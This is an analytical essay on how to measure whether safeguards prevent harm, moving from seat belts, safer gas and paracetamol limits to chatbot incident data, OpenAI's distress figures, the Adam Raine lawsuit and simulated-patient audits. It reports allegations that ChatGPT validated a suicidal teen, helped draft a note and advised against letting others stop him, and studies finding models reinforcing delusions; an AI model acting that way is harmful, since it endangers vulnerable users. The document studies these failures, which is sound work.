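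Multiplying effectiveness by use wrongly assumes that belted and unbelted people face the same dangers. In 2024, 8.8% of front-seat occupants rode unbelted, but unbelted people made up 39.7% of daytime front-seat deaths. If they had crashed as often and as badly as everyone else, their share would have been about 15%. Even with the 60% effectiveness that the National Safety Council lists for light trucks, it would have been only 19%. People who refuse the safeguard are probably at higher risk for other reasons too, so persuading one of them to buckle up should save more lives than the average suggests.

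The official accounts of lives saved also show how credit depends on conventions. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies 1960 to 2012*, a presentation that previewed the report, starts with 1,000 drivers killed in frontal crashes in old cars and adds three technologies in the order in which manufacturers introduced them:

| Technology added | Reduction in remaining deaths | Lives credited | Deaths left |
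|---|---|---|---|
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 121 | 879 |
| Lap and shoulder belt, fastened | 42% | 369 | 510 |
| Front air bag | 25.3% | 129 | 381 |

If these percentages held in any order, counting the air bags first would credit them with saving 253 lives, and counting the steering columns last would credit them with saving only 52. The historical order is sensible because the agency's researchers measured each technology against cars that already had the earlier ones, but it still gives more credit to technologies that came early.

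The same report compares vehicle technology with everything else. From 1960 to 2012, deaths per mile travelled fell by 81%. Kahane credits vehicle technology with a 56% reduction and everything else, including safer roads, less drunk driving and fewer young drivers, with a 57% reduction. The two effects multiply, leaving 44% of 43%, or 19%, of the original risk. The reductions are nearly equal, but the vehicle figure includes the gains from belt laws. If Kahane had grouped those laws with the ones on drunk driving, everything else would have accounted for a clearly larger reduction than vehicle technology.

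Nobody can identify which individual survivors were saved by their seat belts. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2012 by Restraint Use and Minimum Drinking Age Laws* (2013) reports that belts saved 12,174 people in 2012, a number the agency calculated from its estimates of how well belts work.

### Safer gas and smaller packs of painkillers

A seat belt works only if its user puts it on for each trip, while some suicide prevention measures don't require the cooperation of the people they protect. One is means restriction, which reduces access to lethal means across a whole population. The best-known case is the switch to safer household gas in the decades after the Second World War.

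Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, examined British suicide rates from 1960 to 1971. Suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas supply fell, while suicides by other means generally rose. Kreitman considered whether a change in how deaths were classified could explain the pattern, and concluded that the change in the gas supply had probably caused the fall in gas suicides. Kreitman also concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced the pattern.

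This was a before-and-after study, so it depends on a guess about what would have happened without the safer gas. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found evidence that suicide would have risen. Unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971, and in earlier British experience suicide had risen with it. The overall suicide rate fell instead, while suicides that did not involve gas continued to follow unemployment closely. If suicide would otherwise have risen, the counterfactual effect (the difference the safer gas made) was larger than the recorded fall.

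Other countries had different results. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. The table gives suicides per 100,000 people before and after the change of gas, over somewhat different years in each country.

| Country | Suicides involving gas | All suicides | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
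| England and Wales | 10.4 to 1.75 | 24.15 to 16.15 | −33% |
| Netherlands | 1.40 to 0.04 | 6.56 to 8.62 | +31% |
| West Germany | 2.24 to 0.07 | 19.4 to 21.7 | +12% |
| Belgium | 0.70 to 0.09 | 15.75 to 21.07 | +34% |

Gas was involved in 43% of suicides in England and Wales but only 4% in Belgium, so the same safeguard could prevent a far larger share of suicides in England and Wales. In the Netherlands, West Germany and Belgium, suicides by other means rose by at least twice as much as gas suicides fell. People switching to other means, which researchers call substitution, could explain at most half of that rise, so something else must also have been pushing the rates up.

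Lim and colleagues tested for substitution across 29 restrictions on gas, medicines and other poisons. If every prevented death had been replaced by a suicide using another method, a graph of changes in other suicides against changes in suicides by the restricted method would have had a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). This is good evidence against complete substitution in general, although the comparison did not adjust for existing trends. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about gas in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*. Their overview of 20 reviews found fewer deaths involving gas but some evidence of substitution, since other suicides rose in eight of 13 countries. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, though not the one by Lim and colleagues.

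The evidence on painkillers is more contested. In 1998 the United Kingdom limited the size of the paracetamol (acetaminophen) packs that shops could sell. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, evaluated the law with an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a change with what the earlier trend would have predicted. In England and Wales they found 17 fewer deaths per quarter than expected, or 765 over eleven and a quarter years. This was a fall of 43%, or 36% by a more conservative calculation.

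Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had already questioned whether the law had caused the fall in deaths. Using data up to 2004, they also found a drop in paracetamol deaths, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly, so they suspected a general decline in fatal poisonings. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that the law had also covered aspirin and that doctors had been moving to safer antidepressants. They added that failing to rule out coincidence does not prove that a law had no effect.

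The later analysis by Gunnell and colleagues answers part of the objection, because adjusting for deaths from other drugs hardly changed their result. But the sudden drop disappeared when they moved the starting date back nine months, to when manufacturers began changing the packs, although a downward trend remained. They also cite studies that found no effect on deaths in Scotland, which had the same law. The law probably prevented some deaths, but 765 is an uncertain estimate.

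Compliance may explain some of the disagreement. The new gas reached every home on the supply, while the pack limits depended on shops and customers following them. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study in which 46% of overdose patients had bought their tablets in a way that went against the spirit of the rules. Smaller packs also don't address what happens after a first overdose. According to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian hospital study that supports the limits, they are likely to have little effect on repeat poisonings, for which it recommends aftercare.

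### Applying these lessons to chatbots

Multiplying a safeguard's effectiveness by the share of people who use it works for chatbots too. If a reminder to take a break prevented half of the injuries among users who followed it, and one user in ten did so, it would prevent about 5% of all injuries. Retraining the model is more like changing the gas supply, since users do not have to do anything for it to take effect.

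Users can leave the service, however, and some may be injured while using another company's chatbot instead. If that happened with 30% of the 700 injuries that the invented model fix averted on the first service, the fix would prevent only 490 injuries overall. A study that counted only injuries on the first service would miss this, just as a study of gas deaths alone would miss a rise in other suicides. The seat belt figures raise a related worry about safeguards that users can switch off. If the users most at risk are the ones who switch a safeguard off, it may miss far more than 10% of the harm even when 90% of people keep it on.

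The percentages do not carry over to chatbots. The 45% for seat belts is based on records of actual deaths, including a national census of fatal crashes that began in 1975. A test of a chatbot's answers is a response measure. It can show that bad answers have become rarer, but it concerns only $b$. Injuries would fall by the same percentage only if the bad answers that disappeared were as dangerous as those that remained. If 80% of injuries came from a small number of very long conversations that the fix did not improve, the developer could report 70% fewer bad answers overall and have prevented at most 20% of the injuries.

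Cars also change more slowly than chatbots. Kahane reports that follow-up studies found that the effectiveness of belts and front air bags was quite stable over time, so an old estimate remains useful. A developer can replace a model within weeks, and an estimate for the old model may not hold for the new one.

Safer gas could still heat a home, so the people who used it lost little from the change. A chatbot that refused to discuss medication would also give no useful warnings about it, so any injuries those warnings would have prevented must be subtracted from the number that the refusals prevent.

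## Counting chatbot harms and tracing their causes

Comparing technical with social and institutional safeguards numerically takes three steps: counting the harms, showing that a chatbot contributed to them, and working out which measure would have prevented them. The available evidence comes from news reports, lawsuits and statistics that companies publish about their users. People often treat a figure that helps with one step as if it settled all three.

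### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These collections rely mainly on English-language news, court filings and regulators' announcements. The study included an incident only if AI played a material part in it and the report gave enough detail to classify it.

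After a pilot round, two team members coded the incidents independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They recorded the harm to the child, the harm to society and one primary failure mode, meaning the specific way in which the system departed from what it should have done. If a report described several failures, they chose the one closest to the harm. The failure modes fall into four families:

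| Family | Incidents | Share | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 58.5% | Violating the norms of a setting, such as age-appropriateness (398); breaking rules or regulations (227); overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 14.7% | Unreliable performance (128); invented content (47) |
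| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% | Leaks of private information |

Deployment and governance failures outnumber model failures by four to one. Jiao and colleagues conclude that AI harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical rather than merely model-internal", and that testing models is necessary but not enough.

The study covers all AI systems, not only chatbots. Its incidents include a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus, TikTok's recommendations of suicide content, and apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The child in such an image may never have used the software that made it. Preventing deaths and delusions among chatbot users involves a different mix of problems, and the split does not separate chatbots from other AI systems.

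### Failure modes and remedies

The best remedy for a failure in one family may come from another. Jiao and colleagues favour such a remedy in two of the three cases they describe in detail.

In 2023, students at a school in Spain used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The researchers coded this as malicious use, but they propose checking for consent and restricting what the software will generate. In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure, which is one of their model-related categories. Yet they call the error ordinary and blame the severity on the procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the alarm before armed police responded.

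Their third case is the suicide of a 14-year-old who had talked to a Character.AI companion for months. They coded it as overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, which belongs to the deployment family. But a chatbot's humanlike manner comes partly from training. Moving all 146 incidents with this code to the model family would raise that family's share of the total from 14.7% to 25.7% and lower the deployment family's share to 47.6%.

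The most common failure mode, violating the norms of a setting, raises the same difficulty. For example, My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its app in 2023, discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a failure of context, not a model defect. But Snap had the registered ages, and a different system prompt or more training might have kept the chatbot off those topics. If coders also moved a little over a third of the 398 norm-violation incidents to the model family, the two families would be equal in size.

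Recording only one failure per incident makes the split even harder to interpret. In the Character.AI case, the researchers noted that the app also had no procedure for responding to signs of self-harm, but they did not count this failure. If all 1,331 incidents had required both a bad output and a missing human check, coders who always chose the missing check would put no incidents in the model family, even though better outputs would have prevented every one.

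The coders also disagreed fairly often. For a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on failure modes before discussion was 0.67 on a scale called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 0.67 therefore means that the coders disagreed about a third as much as they would have by chance, not that they agreed on 67% of incidents. By convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and a value between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failure modes provisional.

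This weakness may affect the split into four families less than it affects the finer categories. The coders had the most trouble distinguishing violations of a setting's norms from violations of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Confusing either pair leaves an incident in the same family. How the categories are grouped into families probably affects the result more than the coders' disagreements do.

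### Reported incidents and actual harm

An event enters one of these databases only if someone connects it with AI and makes it public. A scandal over fake nudes at a school has many witnesses. But if a man relapses after a chatbot praised him for stopping his psychiatric medication, his relatives may never learn about the conversation, and no reporter will write about it. Jiao and colleagues warn that their sources capture acute, visible events more often than harms that build up in private, such as dependence. It is hard to say which family this bias undercounts more, because unreported bad advice would add to the model family, while unreported dependence on companion apps would mostly add to the deployment family as they define it.

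Counts over time are just as hard to read. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes together three quantities. Their point can be written as

$$R = E \times h \times p$$

where $R$ is the number of database entries, $E$ is exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which harm could occur, $h$ is the number of harmful events per occasion, and $p$ is the average number of entries that each harmful event produces. A rise in $R$ may mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

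The researchers tried this on chatbots and self-harm in the United States. A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many repeated the same story or discussed the problem in general. After removing these, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each entry represented, and the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries produced nearly all of the increase. One was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other was about OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The researchers treat such totals only as a rough lower bound, but even that is too strong, because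 a user with suicidal thoughts has not necessarily been harmed by a chatbot.

### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI published that estimate and two others in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), software searched users' conversations for signs of distress. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, used the company's figure of 800 million weekly users to convert two of the percentages into numbers of people. The table does the same for the third.

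| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are far larger than anything in the incident databases. Jiao and colleagues found 69 incidents, across all AI systems and all years, in which the main harm to a child was self-harm. OpenAI was measuring distress rather than harm, so the gap does not mean that the databases missed a million injuries.

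Some ChatGPT users would be suicidal or psychotic even if chatbots did not exist. If 1 in 1,000 of the 1.2 million users with suicidal signs would injure themselves in the following month without chatbots, that would be 1,200 people. Talking to ChatGPT would then cause 120 more injuries if it raised their risk by 10%, or prevent 120 if it lowered their risk by the same amount. In both cases, OpenAI would report that 0.15% of users show suicidal signs.

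Emotional attachment is somewhat different, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But people may seek out a chatbot because they are already lonely, and an attachment may or may not make their lives worse.

To measure harm, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots, using records of injuries, hospital admissions or deaths in both groups over time. Even then, they would need to know who was already getting worse. Someone who starts talking to a chatbot every night during a crisis may be in hospital a month later because of the crisis rather than the chatbot.

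The percentages are uncertain even as measures of distress. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that small changes in method can greatly alter the results for such rare events. For example, suppose that 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis, and the software detects 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other users, that adds about 500 people, and the company reports a rate of 0.095%. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, the company reports 0.145% for the same users.

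Adding the three percentages would count some users more than once, because some show more than one sign. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly total could also count people repeatedly, since the same person may be in distress for many weeks.

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's data to estimate harm more directly. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They calculated the number of conversations by applying OpenAI's 0.15% figure to the estimated number of American users of all the main chatbots. They based the share of bad replies on OpenAI's tests of successive models.

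| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of bad responses rose because use grew faster than the models improved. The estimates also suggest that most of the tenfold rise in the OECD monitor came from a higher rate of reporting. If bad responses increased 1.7 times and database entries nearly 10 times, then $p$, the number of entries per bad response, rose almost sixfold. The comparison is rough because most of the entries concern deaths, injuries and lawsuits.

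The absolute numbers are probably too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to every conversation on the subject. They also assumed that a percentage measured at one company in late 2025 held for other companies and throughout both years. After accounting for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling or flat, 10% that harm per conversation was rising, and 32% that the trend was impossible to classify.

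Their estimate still measures only the chatbot's responses, not how often a bad answer leads to an injury or how often someone intervenes before it does.

### The death of Adam Raine

Unlike totals, a single case can show how the causes might combine. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He came to confide in it about his mental health, and he died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

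The case is still undecided. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 other lawsuits in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, the court approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The proceeding was still open in October, when an advocacy group representing some of the plaintiffs expected new cases to join it (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

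The family alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, helped him write a note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company never ended the conversation.

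In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also says that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Tuquero adds that OpenAI accuses Adam of breaking its terms of use, which forbid using the chatbot for self-harm, and his family of quoting selectively. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

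Both sides cite counts that are weaker evidence than they seem. ChatGPT may well have both urged Adam to get help 100 times and given him dangerous replies, and the advice to get help would not necessarily have undone their effect. Arshad reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, but ChatGPT's count would include any replies that gave him the number of a suicide hotline.

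#### Four explanations of the same record

The complaint supports tracing the harm to the model. Adam used GPT-4o, and a lawyer for the family told Tuquero that it "relentlessly validated" everything he said. When Adam wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, apart perhaps from his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. OpenAI has acknowledged that some safeguards weaken in long conversations, and the family says Adam was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. If the model was the cause, the remedy is one that agrees with users less and stays reliable for longer. ChatGPT's 100 directions to seek help are evidence that it had some suitable training, and are consistent with that training having worked unevenly.

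Others would blame the product. If the complaint is right about the 377 messages, the software detected the danger but the conversation continued. The family points out that OpenAI's software blocks requests for copyrighted material, and says the company chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety nonprofit, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline and then continuing the conversation does not interrupt a harmful dependence. Ending the conversation might have helped Adam, but it might also have left him alone at a dangerous moment or sent him to another chatbot. OpenAI says he had already obtained information about suicide from at least one other AI platform.

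An explanation centred on the company would have to cover why OpenAI sold this model with these settings. The family's lawyers say they will prove that the company rushed a dangerous version to market to beat its competitors. The evidence for that would be in internal emails, test results and staff recollections, not in the chats. OpenAI had also decided how to act on its own warnings. In December 2025 its website said that it might notify the police about an imminent threat to other people but did not currently refer self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

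In its filing, OpenAI points to Adam's life outside the chats. It cites his earlier suicidal thoughts and says he told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored him when he reached out to them. If so, better mental health care or an adult who knew how to respond might have saved him, whatever ChatGPT wrote. But this is OpenAI's summary of what a distressed teenager said about other people, who may remember it differently.

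The social explanation also depends partly on the chatbot. According to court records cited by Tuquero, Adam wrote that he wanted someone to discover what he was planning and stop him, and ChatGPT advised him not to let that happen. If the excerpt is fair, ChatGPT helped keep other people away, and OpenAI now cites their absence as part of the explanation.

His earlier risk factors do not settle which explanation is right either. They make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they also put him among the users for whom a bad reply was most dangerous. Researchers could send his messages to a newer model and check whether its answers were better, but nobody can find out what he would have done after reading them.

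A coder using Jiao and colleagues' scheme would still have to choose a single failure mode for Adam's death. By analogy with the Character.AI case, the coder would probably choose overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, and the death would count towards deployment and governance. A coder who thought the decisive failure was the weakening of safeguards in long conversations could classify the death under model behaviour, and one who accepted OpenAI's argument about its terms of use could classify it as misuse.

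## Testing whether a safer model means less harm

By most measures, chatbots answer people in distress much better than they did in early 2025. In the formula $H = N \times b \times i \times u$, these measures concern $b$, the share of risky conversations in which the chatbot gives a bad answer. There is far less evidence on whether fewer people get hurt as a result.

### How developers change the answers

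A company has to define better answers in writing before it can train a model to give them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have taken this for play and asked curious questions, which could reinforce the belief. OpenAI wanted it to explain that going without sleep is dangerous and to recommend rest before anything else. The company records such decisions in detailed guides it calls taxonomies, which describe good and bad answers for each kind of sensitive conversation.

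OpenAI then retrained the model and released the update on 3 October 2025. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians contributed. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated different models' replies. OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it afterwards, which matters for interpreting the results.

Other safety measures operate outside the model. ChatGPT's filters block replies that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who have not logged in. OpenAI acknowledges that the filters have let through some replies they should have blocked, usually because the software rated the content as less serious than it was. Lowering the threshold for blocking would catch more of these replies, but it would also block more harmless ones. In 2025, OpenAI also began using a router to pass sensitive conversations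 to a different model, so that a user who had chosen an older model would get replies from a safer one if the conversation turned to a subject such as suicide.

### Three measurements of the October 2025 update

OpenAI used software to grade the new model's answers to more than 1,000 hard test conversations in each category and to estimate how often it answered poorly in real conversations. It also had clinicians compare more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones.

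| Type of conversation | Acceptable answers on hard tests, August to October | Cut in poor answers in real use | Cut in poor answers found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 97% | About 80% | 42% |

The first column looks even better as a cut in poor answers. On psychosis and mania, poor answers fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%, while the clinicians found a cut of 39%. On suicide, the three figures are much closer together, at 61%, 65% and 52%.

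Part of the explanation is that OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Choosing cases this way lowers the old model's score relative to the new one's. If two equally good models each fail a random 30% of questions, and a tester keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 70%. The tests for psychosis and emotional reliance were new in October, so this effect may have been strongest there. The starting point also depends on the test. The addendum splits self-harm into two categories, in which the August model scored 87% and 81% rather than 77%.

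Another difference is that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measurements compared it with the August version of GPT-5. This should have made the clinicians' figure larger, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A 25% cut followed by a 65% cut leaves 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26%, of the original poor answers, so the clinicians should have found a cut of about 74% rather than 39%.

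Who did the grading probably matters more. The software graded answers against the taxonomies OpenAI had used in training, so a model that had learned them would score well even if the taxonomies missed something important. Clinicians could object to answers that the taxonomies allowed.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other, and random disagreement makes any improvement look smaller. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, within the 71 to 77% that OpenAI reports. If poor answers really fell from 40% to 8%, a cut of 80%, these clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 21%, a cut of only 52%. The clinicians' lower estimates of the improvement are therefore not necessarily closer to the truth, though they would be if the disagreements reflected real faults that some clinicians noticed and others missed.

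Only the middle column describes ordinary use, and OpenAI reports it as a relative cut without the underlying rate. A 65% cut could take poor answers from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would prevent ten times as many poor answers. There is good evidence that the October model answered better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The "65 to 80%" figure is best treated as one company's estimate, using its own definition of a poor answer.

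The same update had small effects elsewhere. On a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. When OpenAI used known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to request help with non-violent crime, the share of safe answers rose from 92.6% to 95.7%. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, a persistent user would have an even chance of getting through after about 16 attempts instead of 9, which might discourage a casual misuser but not a determined one.

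### SIM-VAIL: 810 conversations with simulated patients

OpenAI was evaluating its own product. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared models from five companies using a method called SIM-VAIL. They had one language model play a psychiatric patient and recorded how nine others responded.

Each simulated patient had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky, or relying on the chatbot emotionally, which made 30 profiles in all. The man who stopped taking his medication and wants to hear that he was right might fit the profile that combines mania with wanting a belief confirmed. Each simulated patient talked to every model three times,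 for up to ten exchanges each time, which produced 810 conversations.

The simulated patients were told to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe reply, without asking outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Another model acted as judge and scored the chatbot on 13 kinds of risk, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The results below use the judge's overall score for concerning behaviour.

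#### Checking the judge

The researchers recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States, who gave 488 ratings of single exchanges without knowing which model had written them. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Scores from two doctors rating the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge's scores therefore matched a doctor's slightly better than another doctor's did, but the doctors did not agree closely with each other. Most of the doctors did not state a specialty, and none of the ten who did was a psychiatrist. One of the study's own psychiatrists also scored a third of the conversations, each as a whole, and those scores matched the judge's considerably better than the doctors' had.

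The doctors found the patients convincing. They rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine, and 1% as clearly artificial.

The results may also reflect favouritism, because the patient and the judge were both Claude models, as were two of the nine chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. When the researchers used GPT-5 as both patient and judge instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest score, at 1.9. They also found that judges scored output from their own exact model more leniently than other judges did. The ranking at the top seems sound, but the exact scores depend on which model is judging.

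#### What the scores showed

Models differed widely, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the safest and Grok 4 the least safe. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Simulated patients with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and those with OCD received the fewest. Replies were worst when the user aimed to glorify an extreme mental state, rely emotionally on the chatbot, or get help with something risky. When the researchers gave a psychologically healthy simulated user the same six aims, the replies were significantly safer.

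The combination of vulnerability and aim also mattered. Reassurance may be kind to most people, but someone with OCD may seek it repeatedly, and each reassurance sustains the compulsion. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which a reply that would help most users reinforces a particular user's illness. The pattern also makes chatbots harder to improve, because a fix for one risk may worsen another. They suggest that training a chatbot to be more empathetic could reduce overtly harmful replies but make users more dependent on it.

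Other simulations found similar problems. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases of serious harm and created 2,160 scenarios by varying the age, sex and income of the people involved. They tested four models, and a fifth model rated 37% of the classified replies as making further harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely.

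Newer models have done better. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published tests of 77 model variants based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in roughly 2 to 36%, and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped with a farewell note, or wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about himself.

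Developers now also test models with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for an October 2026 update, lists mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad answers. It also lists MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests focused on emergencies, so developers knew less about more ordinary conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship.

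### Does the model or the user matter more in SIM-VAIL?

SIM-VAIL varied the model and the user in the same experiment, so it seems to compare technical and human factors directly. Weilnhammer and colleagues report an F statistic for each factor. Because the experiment was balanced, multiplying F by its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent comparisons behind it) shows how much of the variation in scores each factor explains, in a common unit.

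| Source of variation | Calculation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 102.4 × 8 | 819 |
| User's vulnerability | 105.72 × 4 | 423 |
| User's aim | 26.68 × 5 | 133 |
| Particular combinations of vulnerability and aim | 17.42 × 20 | 348 |
| Particular models reacting to particular vulnerabilities or aims | 4.65 × 32 + 2.31 × 40 | 241 |

The three user rows add up to 904, so the user's profile explains slightly more than the choice of model does. This near tie is weak evidence about real-world use because it depends on which models and users the researchers included. Without the two Grok models, the differences between models would probably have been smaller. If half of the simulated users had been healthy, the differences between users might have been larger.

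The user effect measures how much worse a chatbot's replies become when the user has a particular illness, not how much the illness contributes to an injury. It therefore depends partly on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed close to the minimum score with all 30 profiles. If every model had done the same, the user's profile would have explained almost nothing. In these tests, then, a developer could remove most of the user effect by changing the model.

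In an intervention experiment, researchers took about 500 conversations that had gone wrong and rewrote the patient's last message before the first seriously concerning reply, so that it put less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot's reply became much safer. In a second version, they kept the patient's message and replaced the concerning reply with a safer one. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot scored about 0.4 points lower (safer) on a ten-point scale than in the original conversations, and the difference did not fade significantly. Rewriting the patient's message had the more consistent effect on the next reply, but a company can't make people in a manic episode write more calmly. It can screen its chatbot's replies and rewrite the first bad one before the user sees it, as the researchers propose. The 0.4-point improvement is small, though, so one correction would seldom make a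 dangerous conversation safe.

#### Why simulated users cannot settle the question

SIM-VAIL tests chatbots on simulated patients, who cannot stop taking medication, get a call from a sister, close the app, switch to a different chatbot or end up in hospital. The experiment therefore excludes $i$ and $u$, the terms that most social and institutional measures affect. If a nurse's weekly phone call prevented half of all relapses, SIM-VAIL scores would not change.

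In the study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the patient's messages followed clinical models in which the illness worsens in stages, so the patient would deteriorate however well the chatbot answered. That is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot recognises a growing danger, but it cannot show whether good answers prevent it.

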